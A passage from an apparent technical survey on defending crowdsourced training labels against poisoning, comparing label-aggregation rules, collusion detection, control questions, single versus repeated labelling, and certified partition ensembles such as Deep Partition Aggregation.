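| Look-alike animals (Dopanim) | 5 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Object photographs (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

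The new model's lead over Dawid–Skene is small everywhere, and with 51 votes per item the choice of rule makes no practical difference. The film-review results also cast doubt on some figures from Purificato and colleagues, who report that Dawid–Skene got 50.2% of the labels right on what appears to be the same dataset, no better than chance. They suggest that two other rules with similar scores may make unsuitable assumptions. But all three rules scored above 91 in the item-response benchmark, so a fault in Purificato and colleagues' run seems more likely.

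The benchmark's attack test randomised all the labels of up to half of the 20 people who had labelled the animals. Every rule coped with a few random labellers. Dawid–Skene did better than the item-response models when there were few random labellers and worse when there were many. The new models' advantage over majority voting grew with the number of random labellers.

These attackers are weak because they label at random, which spreads their votes over all 15 animal classes. The 20 annotators were right 66% of the time on average. If half of them label at random, a vote is right about 36% of the time, and the average wrong class gets less than 5% of the votes. If the same half all choose one wrong class, that class gets at least 50% of the votes and the right one only 33%. Karge's formula gives a limit of about 39% malicious annotators for such a coordinated attack, and the limit would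 be lower for species that honest annotators already confuse.

The models may also penalise selective liars too lightly. In the simplest one, a wrong answer lowers a worker's estimated ability in proportion to how likely the worker was to be right. For a worker with θ = 1, a mistake on an easy item (*d* = −2) counts about three and a half times as much as one on a hard item (*d* = 2). Attackers make an item look harder by disputing it, which reduces the penalty for their own wrong answers on that item.

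In a separate test without attackers, the researchers kept only one, two, three or four votes per animal. The item-response models beat majority voting in every case. With only one vote, there are no others to compare it with, so any gain probably comes from better confidence estimates rather than better labels.

### Eight rules against liars

*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compares eight rules under a wider range of attacks. It classifies attacks by goal (indiscriminate or targeted), knowledge and strategy. Attackers may know only their own items, some of the other workers' answers, or every answer and the voting rule. They may follow a simple strategy, such as always lying, or calculate the most damaging votes.

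The researchers' two real datasets, which Miao and colleagues also attacked, are product listings with three honest votes per item and tweets with twenty. In the simplest test, the researchers added malicious workers who lied on every item, until they made up 60% of the workforce. *Robust Crowdsourcing and Federated Learning under Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, 2021) calls this a "non-collusive strategy", but the workers' lies still match because there are only two labels to choose from.

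Each score below is the area under the curve of a rule's accuracy as the malicious share of workers rises from zero to 50%. Higher scores are better, but they are useful only for comparing rules on the same dataset.

| Rule | How it judges workers | Products, 3 votes | Tweets, 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | confusion matrix | 42.9 | 34.0 |
| LAA-S | neural network | 40.1 | 34.1 |
| KOS | one reliability score | 38.5 | 33.6 |
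| Majority vote | treats all alike | 34.8 | 32.9 |
| Hard penalty | penalties for disputed votes | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| BCC | confusion matrix | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Soft penalty | penalties for disputed votes | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| PM | one reliability score | 30.9 | 34.1 |

With three votes, the choice of rule mattered a great deal, and four of the seven more sophisticated rules did worse than a plain majority vote. With twenty votes, majority voting came last, but only about two points behind the best rule. A rule's type is a poor guide to how well the rule will resist an attack. Dawid–Skene and BCC both use confusion matrices, yet on the products they came first and sixth.

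Majority voting lost accuracy almost steadily as malicious workers joined. Dawid–Skene, BCC, KOS and PM held up better against small numbers of them, but their accuracy collapsed towards zero once the malicious share passed 40% to 50%. A requester can't tell from good labels how close one of these four rules is to collapse.

On artificial data with 20% malicious workers, all the rules became more resistant to attack as the number of votes per item rose from five to thirty. Increasing the number of items per worker from 100 to 400 made no significant difference. Majority voting and the two penalty rules performed worse when one class was much more common than the other. Purificato and colleagues' condition predicts this for majority voting.

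Tahmasebian and colleagues then had malicious workers label a random share of their items correctly. Under majority voting, this only weakened the attack, because the attackers cast fewer false votes. Under the more robust rules, a small share of correct labels made the attack more effective by hiding the attackers, but at larger shares the extra correct labels outweighed this benefit. When attackers labelled more than 70% of their items correctly, accuracy rose steadily with that share under every rule.

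### Lying only on chosen items

In the targeted test, malicious workers lied on a fixed set of items (20% of the products or 10% of the tweets) and told the truth on the rest. As more of them joined, accuracy on the targeted items fell, but overall accuracy rose because most of their labels were right. A requester who tracked only overall accuracy would think the new workers were improving the dataset.

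Dawid–Skene, the best rule for the products against people who always lied, was among the worst here, because the attackers' honest votes raised their estimated reliability. LAA-S held up best. It uses one small neural network to compress all the votes on an item into a single label and another to reconstruct the votes from that label, without giving any worker an explicit score. It isn't clear which rule came second. The paper's summary lists BCC, but its detailed results favour the soft penalty and show that BCC's accuracy on targeted items fell as badly as Dawid–Skene's.

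When attackers knew every honest vote and the voting rule in use, and aimed to spoil as many labels as possible, accuracy under all eight rules fell to zero at a much lower share of attackers than before. LAA-S still did slightly better than the others, followed by KOS. In the targeted version of this attack, LAA-S was again first and the soft penalty second.

These rankings may overstate the advantage of the top rules. The attack, adapted from Miao and colleagues' formula, did the most damage when the reward for looking reliable was high. The researchers included that reward only against rules that use confusion matrices, so LAA-S, KOS and the soft penalty were tested against a version without it. The targeted version also covered only five tweets (0.5%), so a single tweet moved the score by 20 percentage points. The evidence for LAA-S is stronger in the simpler targeted test, which used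 the same false labels against every rule and covered far more items.

### Finding the attackers

A requester can try to identify attackers instead of tolerating them. Tahmasebian and colleagues took their two penalty rules from 2014 work by Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman. Both rules use only disputed items, meaning those on which workers disagreed.

The soft penalty for a vote is one divided by the number of workers who gave the item that label, and a worker's penalty is the average over their disputed items. All six photographs that Ana, Ben and Sam labelled are disputed, because Sam always lied. Sam was alone on five of them, so his penalty is (5 × 1 + ½)/6, or 0.92. Ben's is 0.50. Ana made no mistakes, but her penalty is 0.58 because only she recognised the third truck.

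The hard penalty assigns responsibility for each label on each disputed item to one worker who gave it, and spreads this responsibility as evenly as possible. Sam is responsible for the five labels that only he gave, while Ana and Ben split the other seven, with three for one and four for the other.

Both penalties catch Sam because he is usually alone. But if three attackers outvote two honest workers on an item, the soft penalty is one-third for each attacker and one-half for each honest worker. Tahmasebian and colleagues say this rule succeeds against targeted attacks because it punishes malicious workers who form the majority on a disputed item, which is hard to reconcile with their formula.

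Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for collusion in how often each pair of workers agrees. If two honest workers make their mistakes independently, their reliabilities fix how often they should agree:

$$\pi\,[\alpha\alpha'+(1-\alpha)(1-\alpha')]+(1-\pi)\,[\beta\beta'+(1-\beta)(1-\beta')]$$

Here α and β belong to one worker and α′ and β′ to the other. Because a few numbers describe each worker, a large table of agreement rates among honest workers follows a simple pattern. The method finds the closest such pattern and splits the workers into two groups by whether they fit it. It then combines the suspected attackers' votes into a single extra vote, so forty colluding accounts have no more votes than one person.

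The agreement rates don't show which group is honest. The requester must either assume that most workers are honest, as Jagabathula and colleagues do, or name one trusted worker, who could be one of the requester's own staff, and treat that worker's group as the honest one. If 90 of 100 workers were colluding, a requester who assumed an honest majority would pick the attackers, while one who named a trusted worker could in principle still identify the ten honest workers.

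The method's other assumptions are more demanding. The number of honest workers must exceed the square of the number of classes, so labelling cars and trucks requires at least five honest workers. Labelling the 15 kinds of animals requires at least 226, but only 20 people labelled them. Honest workers must also make their mistakes independently, so a mistake that many of them share, like the one over small banks' websites on PhishTank, could look like collusion. Attackers must also not see the honest votes, whereas Miao and colleagues' disguised attackers read those votes to choose their lies.

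Small targeted attacks are hard to detect from agreement rates. Suppose two colluders lie together on 5% of their items and label the rest independently with 90% accuracy. They agree on 82.9% of items, while independent workers with the same overall accuracy would agree on 75.2%. The pair must label about 130 of the same items before this gap exceeds chance by two standard errors. If they lie on only 1%, they must share about 2,400 items. In the product dataset, the average honest worker labelled 141 items in total.

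### Control questions on disputed items

Control questions check workers against known answers rather than against each other, but attackers who lie selectively usually pass. An attacker who lies on 5% of photographs and is right 90% of the time on the rest will, on average, get 14.5% of randomly chosen control questions wrong, compared with 10% for an honest worker. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, the attacker passes 83% of the time and the honest worker 93%.

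The requester can do better by choosing control questions from photographs on which the vote was close. Suppose each photograph gets five votes, and two of the voters on each attacked photograph are colluding attackers. The vote then splits three to two on about 97% of the attacked photographs, compared with 8% of the others. Attacked photographs make up 5% of the collection but 39% of the photographs with close votes.

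An expert now determines the true labels of some photographs with close votes, and the requester uses these photographs as control questions for workers who haven't yet labelled them. If the attackers keep lying on their targets, they get 45% of the questions wrong, and their chance of passing the same test falls from 83% to about 10%. An honest worker's chance stays at 93%. In practice honest workers would do worse, because photographs that are hard to label also get close votes, so the pass mark might have to be lower.

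The test needs an expert to supply the correct answers. If the requester used the majority label instead, it would be wrong on a quarter of the attacked photographs with close votes, and honest workers who labelled those photographs correctly would fail. reCAPTCHA avoided paying experts by making control words from readings on which visitors agreed, but this method would rarely test selective liars on the items they lie about.

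Colluding attackers can also defeat the selection by casting all five votes on a photograph, which leaves no disagreement to attract the expert's attention. The requester should therefore keep some randomly chosen control questions. Attackers who know the policy could also answer truthfully whenever they see one of their targets again, so the requester would have to keep the policy secret or check votes already cast.

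### The best rule for each attack

The experiments differ in their data, attackers and measures of success, so the next table supports comparisons within a row but not between studies.

| Study and data | Votes per item | Attack | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purificato and colleagues, theory | any odd number | none; equally reliable, independent workers | majority vote, if accuracy on both classes is equal and exceeds the common class's share |
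| *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, animals | 5 | random labels from a few annotators | Dawid–Skene ahead of the item-response models |
| Same study and data | 5 | random labels from up to half the annotators | item-response models ahead of Dawid–Skene |
| Tahmasebian and colleagues, products | 3 | lies on every item | Dawid–Skene, then LAA-S |
| Same study, tweets | 20 | lies on every item | no clear winner |
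| Same study, products and tweets | 3 and 20 | lies on chosen items only | LAA-S |
| Same study, products and tweets | 3 and 20 | calculated votes, full knowledge, indiscriminate | LAA-S by a little; every rule collapsed early |
| Same study, products and tweets | 3 and 20 | calculated votes, full knowledge, targeted | LAA-S, with only five tweets attacked |

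## One vote per item: letting the learner absorb the errors

A requester who can afford 10,000 votes could label 2,000 photographs five times each or 10,000 photographs once each. In the crowd from the worked example, where 72% of votes are right, five-vote majorities would give about 1,725 right labels and 275 wrong ones. Single votes would give 7,200 right labels and 2,800 wrong ones.

The smaller, cleaner set is better for anyone who needs the labels themselves, as PhishTank's users do, or who will use them to test a model. For training, the larger set can be better even though more than a quarter of its labels are wrong. A simple model can't memorise every photograph and has to give similar photographs the same label. Training therefore works rather like a vote among similar photographs, and the right labels outvote the wrong ones if the wrong ones are scattered.

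### When single labels win

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, studied this choice for tasks with two classes. They assumed that all workers are equally accurate, do better than chance and make mistakes independently. They also stopped buying votes on an item once the result was certain, so a majority of three often took only two votes.

Their example is a model that learns who counts as a senior citizen from labelled ages, where the right answer is everyone over 65. A model that can only draw one dividing line will put it in roughly the right place despite many wrong labels, and extra examples near 65 help it more than cleaner labels do. A model that can split the ages into any number of ranges may create a separate range for every wrong label.

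In simulations with 500 votes and workers who were right 75% of the time, single labels worked best for logistic regression, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, and for support vector machines. Repeated labels worked best for decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour models, which can follow individual examples closely.

The number of features (the measurements that describe each item) also matters, because more features give even a simple model more ways to fit wrong labels. Lin and colleagues trained logistic regression on 12 real datasets with simulated workers who were right only 55% of the time. Repeated labels did better than single labels only on the five datasets with 100 or more features.

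Extra votes per item add little accuracy when workers are barely better than chance. A majority of three is right 57.5% of the time when each worker is 55% accurate, and 84.4% of the time when each is 75% accurate. With decision trees, single labels overtook repeated labels at a budget of about 4,000 votes when workers were 55% accurate, and at about 60,000 when they were 75% accurate.

The researchers also used a theoretical bound in which the number of items needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ξ)², where ξ is the share of wrong labels. By this factor alone, *m* noisy labels are worth about

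$$m\,(1-2\xi)^2$$

clean ones. The next table applies it to the crowd from the worked example.

| Votes per photograph | Photographs labelled | Labels right | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 72.0% | 1,936 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 80.9% | 1,271 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 86.2% | 1,050 |
| 9 | 1,111 | 92.4% | 798 |

Stopping early would narrow the gap, raising the figure for three votes to about 1,590, but single labels would still do better. The full bound also depends on how flexible the model is, and repeated labels do better under it when the model is very flexible.

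### Later experiments

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, trained three language models of different sizes on four tasks, such as spotting offensive posts, using 12,000 votes per task. Labelling 12,000 texts once beat labelling 4,000 texts three times for every model and task, though often by only one or two points. As a compromise, they also labelled 10,000 texts once, trained a model, and added two more votes for each of the 1,000 texts whose labels the model fitted worst. On average, this slightly improved on single labels in the offensive-post task and a sentence-comparison task.

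Another drawback of single votes is that Dawid–Skene can't rate workers who never label the same item. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) compare workers with a model instead of with each other. They train the model on the raw labels, treat its predictions as provisional truth, and use them to estimate each worker's confusion matrix. Then they train again, using these estimates to decide how far to trust each label.

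For two classes and equally accurate workers, they prove that one label per item is the best use of a large budget if accuracy is at least 82.5%. In their experiments, single labels gave better results than repeated labels at much lower accuracies, even when about four-fifths of the simulated workers guessed at random. The same was true with real crowd labels from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

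Without a way to rate workers or correct for noise, collecting several votes per item can work better than collecting one. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, trained ordinary neural networks to read handwritten digits from noisy labels. Repeated labels became more valuable as the noise increased, and at very high noise levels a network trained on single labels learned nothing. But their simulation drew new votes every time the network went through the data, whereas a requester normally buys a fixed set of votes.

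*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) reports that, when the budget for outlining objects in images is limited, repeated labels are worth buying only if the training method learns from each annotator's labels separately. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) instead studies how to predict the way a whole panel would label each item. At all 15 budget levels in its simulation, spreading the votes over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer.

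None of these studies included workers who gave wrong labels on purpose, so they show how well a learner copes with mistakes, which is an easier problem than poisoning.

### A fixed price per label

*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) allows for deliberate lies. In its basic case, at least 70% of workers always label correctly, and the rest may answer however they like, including in collusion. The requester chooses an acceptable error rate ε for the finished model and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. The theory assumes that some model of the chosen type would make no mistakes, and that there is an efficient way to find a model that fits a set of correct labels.

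Such a method may fail badly if even a few labels are wrong, so the obvious approach is to buy enough votes to make every label right. The votes needed per item then grow with the logarithm of the number of items, as in the worked example.

A lower target error requires more items, and therefore more votes on each one. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the requester can avoid the increase in votes per item. For a low enough target error, the total number of votes is at most a fixed multiple of the number of correct labels the method needs. Each worker labels only one item, so a patient attacker cannot build a good record.

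Their algorithm trains three models:

1. It labels a small set of photographs by large majority votes and trains model A on them. A's error rate can be as high as ½√ε, or 5% if the target is 1%.
2. It then looks for A's mistakes in a much larger set. It asks randomly chosen workers about each photograph, one at a time, and drops the photograph as soon as most of the votes so far agree with A. Photographs that survive about log(1/ε) votes are probably ones that A gets wrong. The algorithm labels these, and a small random sample, by large majority votes. Model B trains on a mixture in which A is wrong half the time.
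3. Model C trains on photographs about which A and B disagree, again labelled by large majority votes.

The finished classifier takes a majority vote of A, B and C. If each has an error rate of at most *r* on the kind of photographs chosen to train it, the combined error rate is at most

$$3r^2-2r^3$$

For *r* = 5%, this is 0.725%, below the 1% target. The vote among models corrects ordinary prediction errors, and it works because the votes among workers have already removed the false labels.

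The savings come from the search for A's mistakes, the only step that covers the large set. The algorithm drops a photograph that A labels correctly after at most 2.5 votes on average. It keeps at least four in seven of the photographs that A mislabels, which is enough to train B.

A fixed number of votes per label can still be large. Suppose a model needs 10,000 correct labels for an error rate of 1% and 1,000 for an error rate of 10%. With 70% perfect workers and a 95% chance of success, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 162 votes per photograph for the obvious approach. The new algorithm would need about 66 votes for each of the 10,000 labels for A's and C's photographs alone. For a target error rate of 0.01%, with a million labels, the figures would be 219 and about 8. Finding A's mistakes and training B would take further votes, so the new algorithm's advantage is clearest for very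 accurate models.

The theorem doesn't show that one vote per item is enough. Awasthi and colleagues point out that a requester who asks one random worker about each item, and ignores who answered, faces a much older problem called malicious misclassification noise. Learning efficiently under this noise has long been an open problem, even for very simple types of model.

### When most workers are hostile

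Once attackers exceed the breakdown share, taking a majority vote over more workers makes the labels worse. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) considers one worker per item and no other information, with a share α of perfect workers. In the simple case it analyses, the best error rate the requester can hope to guarantee is about 1 − α. If 70% of workers are hostile, this rate is about 70%, which is worse than guessing.

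A few answers from a trusted expert can change this. Suppose 30 workers out of 100 are perfect and 70 are hostile. Awasthi and colleagues' method sends a photograph to the expert if the majority on it is 85% or less, and then removes every worker who got it wrong. If all 70 attackers lie about a photograph, the vote splits 70 to 30 and the method removes all 70. If only 20 lie, the vote splits 80 to 20 and it removes those 20. If only ten lie, the majority is 90% and the label is right. The attackers can never form a majority above 85% for a false label, because the 30 perfect workers always vote against it.

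The method needs at most 2/α expert answers, or six in this example, however large the dataset is. If 40% of workers are perfect, one expert answer is enough. However, the method needs more votes from the crowd, since the total grows at least in proportion to 1/α.

This is a version of choosing control questions from close votes, with a proof that it works. But the proof assumes that each worker always gives the same answer to the same photograph. Real attackers could share the answers to the control questions, as they could with any small set, and then go back to lying.

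The honest workers must also be perfect, because a single mistake could get them removed. Zeng and Shen relax this requirement, allowing mistakes as long as the chance of one on any photograph is below α/16. The number of expert answers still doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. With 80% of workers hostile, honest workers would have to be right more than 98.75% of the time. Honest workers who are right 90% of the time, as in the worked example, would not meet the α/16 limit even if there were no attackers.

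Awasthi and colleagues also consider a crowd with no perfect workers. More than half are good, meaning their error rate is at most ε, and the rest have an error rate of at least 4ε. Two good workers disagree on at most 2ε of items, while a good and a bad worker disagree on at least 3ε, so the requester can find all the good workers by comparing pairs. But if good workers are wrong 10% of the time, the method is only sure to catch people who are wrong at least 40% of the time. It may miss someone who lies about only a few chosen trucks, because their error rate can be far lower than that.

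### Scattered lies and chosen targets

The results differ mainly in what they allow dishonest workers to do.

| Result | Honest workers | Dishonest workers | Expert answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | all equally accurate, better than chance | none | none |
| Khetan and colleagues | fixed error rates for each worker | none, though some workers may guess | none |
| Awasthi and colleagues, clear honest majority | perfect | may collude and choose what to lie about | none |
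| Awasthi and colleagues, any honest share α | perfect | may collude and choose what to lie about | at most 2/α |
| Zeng and Shen | wrong less than α/16 of the time on any item | may collude and choose what to lie about | a fixed number |

Lin and colleagues' assumptions can still fit some poisoned crowds. The learner can't distinguish the crowd in the worked example from a crowd of mediocre workers, so the case for single labels holds there.

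The assumptions no longer fit when attackers lie only about trucks. In the last three rows of the table, attackers can lie selectively in this way, but the requester still assigns photographs to workers at random. None of these guarantees applies if workers choose their own tasks.

An attacker who can choose tasks needs the least effort to change a label that rests on a single vote. That matters if the label itself is the target, or if the model is flexible enough to memorise it. But an attacker who wants the model to fail on trucks in general has to corrupt a large share of the truck labels, and in that case collecting one label per photograph can be safer than collecting several. Suppose 2.7% of the photographs show trucks, as in Dahme's traffic recordings, and honest workers always recognise them.

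| Use of 10,000 votes | Trucks labelled | Votes to change one chosen truck | Votes to change half the trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote on each of 10,000 photographs | 270 | 1 | 135 |
| Five votes on each of 2,000 photographs | 54 | 3 | 81 |

Single labels make the second attack require more votes because they cover five times as many trucks. This works only if the requester can find more trucks to label. With the about 182 truck clips in Dahme's training data, changing the labels on half of them would take 91 votes under single labels and 273 under a majority of five.

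The compromise of relabelling only suspicious items may fail against this kind of attack. Dahme's poisoned model classified nearly all trucks as cars, so it would probably rank the 134 honest truck labels as more suspicious than the 48 false ones. The requester would then use the extra votes to confirm labels that were already right. The method of Khetan and colleagues could have the same problem, because it would lower its reliability estimates for workers who had labelled those trucks correctly.

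Choosing some items for relabelling at random avoids relying on the poisoned model. A random sample of 1,000 from Dahme's roughly 6,700 training clips would contain about 27 trucks, seven of them with false labels. Two more honest votes on each clip would correct those seven, and the requester would learn that about a quarter of the trucks had the wrong label.

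## Models trained on separate parts of the data

When a developer trains one model on a whole dataset, every false label can influence every prediction. A partition ensemble trains each of its models on a separate part of the data, so each false label can influence only one model. The developer can then prove that a small number of false labels could not have changed a given prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the method and the proof, which they call a certificate, in *Deep Partition Aggregation*.

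### From a vote among models to a certificate

The method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each photograph to one of *N* parts. For example, the developer can add up the photograph's pixel values, divide by *N* and use the remainder as the number of the part.
2. The developer trains one model on each part.
3. Every model classifies the new photograph, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed order wins.

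The rule that assigns each photograph to a part can use only the photograph itself. If it used the photograph's position in the file, an attacker who removed one photograph could shift thousands of others into different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, because otherwise a model's vote could change without any attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the photographs before training and fix the random numbers used in training.

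Suppose that 70 out of 100 models classify a photograph as a car and 30 as a truck. Altering one label changes one part of the data, and so at most one model. At worst, that model switches from "car" to "truck", which narrows the lead of 40 votes by two. After 19 altered labels, "car" still wins by at least 51 to 49. After 20, the vote could be tied at 50 each. The prediction therefore survives 20 altered labels if "car" wins ties, and 19 if "truck" does. In general, the number of altered labels that a prediction is certain to survive is

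$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-\tau}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Here *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winning class and *n*₂ the number for its closest rival. The brackets mean rounding down, and τ is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 if it would lose one. If the 30 dissenting models had split evenly between trucks and buses, the certificate would rise to 27. It cannot exceed half the number of models, even when they all agree.

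The proof applies to any two datasets that differ in at most *r* labels, so it holds whether the developer has the clean dataset or the poisoned one. If attackers altered no more than *r* labels before the developer received the data, training on the original labels would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, because the ensemble's wrong predictions can be certified too.

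Keeping the parts separate limits how many models a false label can reach. In bagging, an older method, each model trains on its own random sample of the data, so one false label can reach many models. If each sample contains half the data, a false label reaches about half the models. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantees for bagging are probabilistic, whereas those for a partition ensemble are certain.

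### When attackers can change only labels

The basic method also covers attackers who add or remove photographs. It counts a changed label as two alterations, since this amounts to removing one labelled photograph and adding another. Crowd workers can usually change only the labels, and Levine and Feizi give a separate version for this case.

In this version, the developer can trust the photographs but not the labels. The developer sorts the photographs by their pixel values and assigns one to each part in turn. The parts are then equal in size, and changing a label can't move a photograph to another part.

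Every model can also learn from all the photographs without their labels. For example, a program can learn what digits look like by rotating images and predicting the rotation. The developer runs this stage once and shares the result among all the models. Each model then uses the labels in its own part of the data to learn which visual patterns belong to which class.

Levine and Feizi's theorem assumes that no photograph appears twice with different labels. A requester who has bought several votes per photograph would therefore normally combine each photograph's votes into one label before dividing up the data.

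### What more parts cost

Splitting the data into more parts gives more models, which raises the limit on the certificate, but each model gets fewer labels and makes more mistakes. The next table shows Levine and Feizi's results for attacks that change only labels. The last column gives the number of altered labels at which the ensemble was still both correct and certified on half of the test images.

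| Dataset | Parts | Labels per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Altered labels tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| Object photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| Object photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
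| Object photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50 | 784 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

On the object photographs, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points and raised the tolerance to altered labels almost sixteenfold. The best earlier method tolerated 175 altered labels on the same data. Training the 1,000 small models took about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 47 minutes for the 50 larger ones.

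The loss of accuracy is small mainly because the models had already learned from the unlabelled photographs. The basic method doesn't allow this, and its accuracy on the same photographs without an attack fell from 70.2% with 50 parts to 44.5% with 1,000. The tolerance fell too, from nine alterations with 50 parts to five with 250, because adding parts helps only while the models are still accurate enough to agree.

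The largest tolerances in the table are only about 1.1% of the digit labels, 0.8% of the object labels and 0.4% of the traffic-sign labels. Levine and Feizi reached a far higher share in a special case with one label per model. A program first sorted 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 into two groups by appearance. Each label then counted as one vote on which group contained the 1s. The classifier was 95.5% accurate and could tolerate 5,952 altered labels, or 45.8% of the total. All the votes were on one question, as in a majority vote by thousands of workers on a single photograph, and few labelling tasks are that simple.

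Dividing the data hurts accuracy most for rare classes. An ensemble would need at least 96 parts to certify any prediction against the 48 altered labels in Dahme's traffic recordings. Each part would contain about 70 recordings, only two of them of trucks. Models trained on so few trucks would probably label most trucks as cars, and because their votes would be almost unanimous, these wrong predictions would receive large certificates.

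### Looking inside each model

Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that an attacker who changes one label in a model's part of the data controls that model's vote. This is very pessimistic for a model trained on 1,000 labels. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many labels an attacker would have to alter to switch each model to each other class. They then find the combination of switches that changes the ensemble's prediction with the fewest altered labels.

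Suppose four models vote "car" and one votes "truck". Counting votes alone gives a certificate of one altered label, because two switched models would change the result. If switching the four "car" models takes 3, 5, 8 and 10 altered labels, the attacker needs at least 3 + 5 = 8, and the certificate rises to seven. With more than two classes, the attacker can also move votes to or from a third class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that a computer can still efficiently find the attack that alters the fewest labels, in time that grows with the square of the number of parts.

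The harder problem is to find the number for each model. The researchers use a mathematical result about extremely wide neural networks, whose training is equivalent to a much simpler method. If the developer also limits how closely the model can fit individual labels, a setting called strong regularisation, one version of the model reduces to a weighted vote:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i Q_i\,y_i$$

Here *y*ᵢ is +1 if training photograph *i* has the label "truck" and −1 if it has the label "car", and *Q*ᵢ measures that photograph's similarity to the new one. A positive score means "truck". The weights don't depend on the labels, so the attacker does best by altering the most influential labels first. If five labels contribute 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 to a score of 9, altering the first two changes the score to −1 and the prediction to "car".

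Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested the method on the same digits and object photographs as the 2020 study, and on the images of 1s and 7s. Their second version of the model, based on regression, gave these results with strong regularisation:

| Dataset | Parts | Altered labels tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Object photographs | 10 | 219 |
| Object photographs | 1,000 | 173 |
| Handwritten digits | 12 | 356 |
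| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 82 |

Counting votes among ten models could never certify a prediction against more than five altered labels, so 219 is a large improvement. But these figures are all lower than the 392 and 485 that Levine and Feizi obtained with different models and 1,000 and 1,200 parts. The newer figures are also medians over correctly classified images only, which makes them look somewhat better. With weak regularisation, looking inside the models added little, because one altered label could often change a model's vote.

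Dividing the data may not help at all. In Mohgaonkar and colleagues' comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of models of the same kind. On the 1s and 7s, one such model was still right and certified on close to 80% of the test images at an attack size where the best ensemble of models of its kind could certify none. On the object photographs, a single model still had some predictions certified against 1,000 altered labels, or 2% of the data.

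*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is more favourable to partition ensembles. If its conjecture is true, they come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided that the models learn as much as possible from their data. The two findings are compatible, because a single model could still do better within that constant factor. The comparison between single models and ensembles also covers only the few kinds of model for which researchers can calculate such certificates.

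These calculations are slow. Certifying one object photograph took about five seconds on average with 50 parts and just under two minutes with 500. At those speeds, 10,000 predictions would take about 14 hours with 50 parts and about two weeks with 500. Certifying one digit took from eight seconds to about four minutes. Counting votes takes almost no time once the models have made their predictions.

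The certificates for single models are exact only for infinitely wide networks, but they become more accurate for real networks as the networks get wider. For ensembles with more than two classes, the researchers calculated upper and lower limits, which were nearly equal. They also tried a looser method that works for ordinary networks. It improved on counting votes, but it took so much computing that they tested it on only one dataset, split into a few parts.

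### Assigning items by estimated risk

A fixed rule spreads false labels over the parts more or less at random. Some researchers have tried to estimate which labels an attacker is likely to have altered and assign those items more carefully. Mauri, Apolloni and Damiani (2023), in *Robust ML model ensembles via risk-driven anti-clustering of training data*, treat items close to the boundary between two classes as the riskiest, because false labels there distort a model most. They find the items that determine the boundary, give them the highest risk score, remove them and repeat this on the rest.

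Mauri and colleagues then put similar risky items into different parts. If an attacker alters one label, other models are trained on the honest labels of similar items and can outvote the damaged model. They report better results than with a single model or the other methods they tested when between 6% and 25% of the training data was poisoned.

*Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) compares spreading the riskiest items evenly across models with sending them all to one model, which leaves that model more exposed to protect the rest. On a collection of emails with 2% to 11% of the labels altered, a single model trained on all the data caught 80.4% of the spam on average. Sending the riskiest emails to one model in an ensemble raised the detection rate by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for assigning emails by a fixed rule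 and 1.3 for spreading the riskiest ones evenly. Ensembles of 9 or 15 models, far fewer than Levine and Feizi used, gave the best results.

The advantage over a fixed rule is small, and Bena and colleagues tuned their risk thresholds separately for each attack, which a developer couldn't do without knowing the attack. When a looser test was used to choose the riskiest items, the same approach did 46.8 percentage points worse than a single model, presumably because far too many emails went to the sacrificed model.

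On a second dataset, of molecules, dividing the data failed even when the researchers gave the program the exact list of false labels. The ensembles recognised 72.2% of the target class, compared with 79.3% for a single model. The dataset was small, and the false labels were concentrated in a few groups of similar molecules. Moving the mislabelled molecules left most models with almost no examples of some groups.

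Both methods also lose Levine and Feizi's certificate, because they use the labels to estimate risk. Altering one label can move the estimated boundary, change the risk scores of other items and send them to different parts, so one false label can affect many models.

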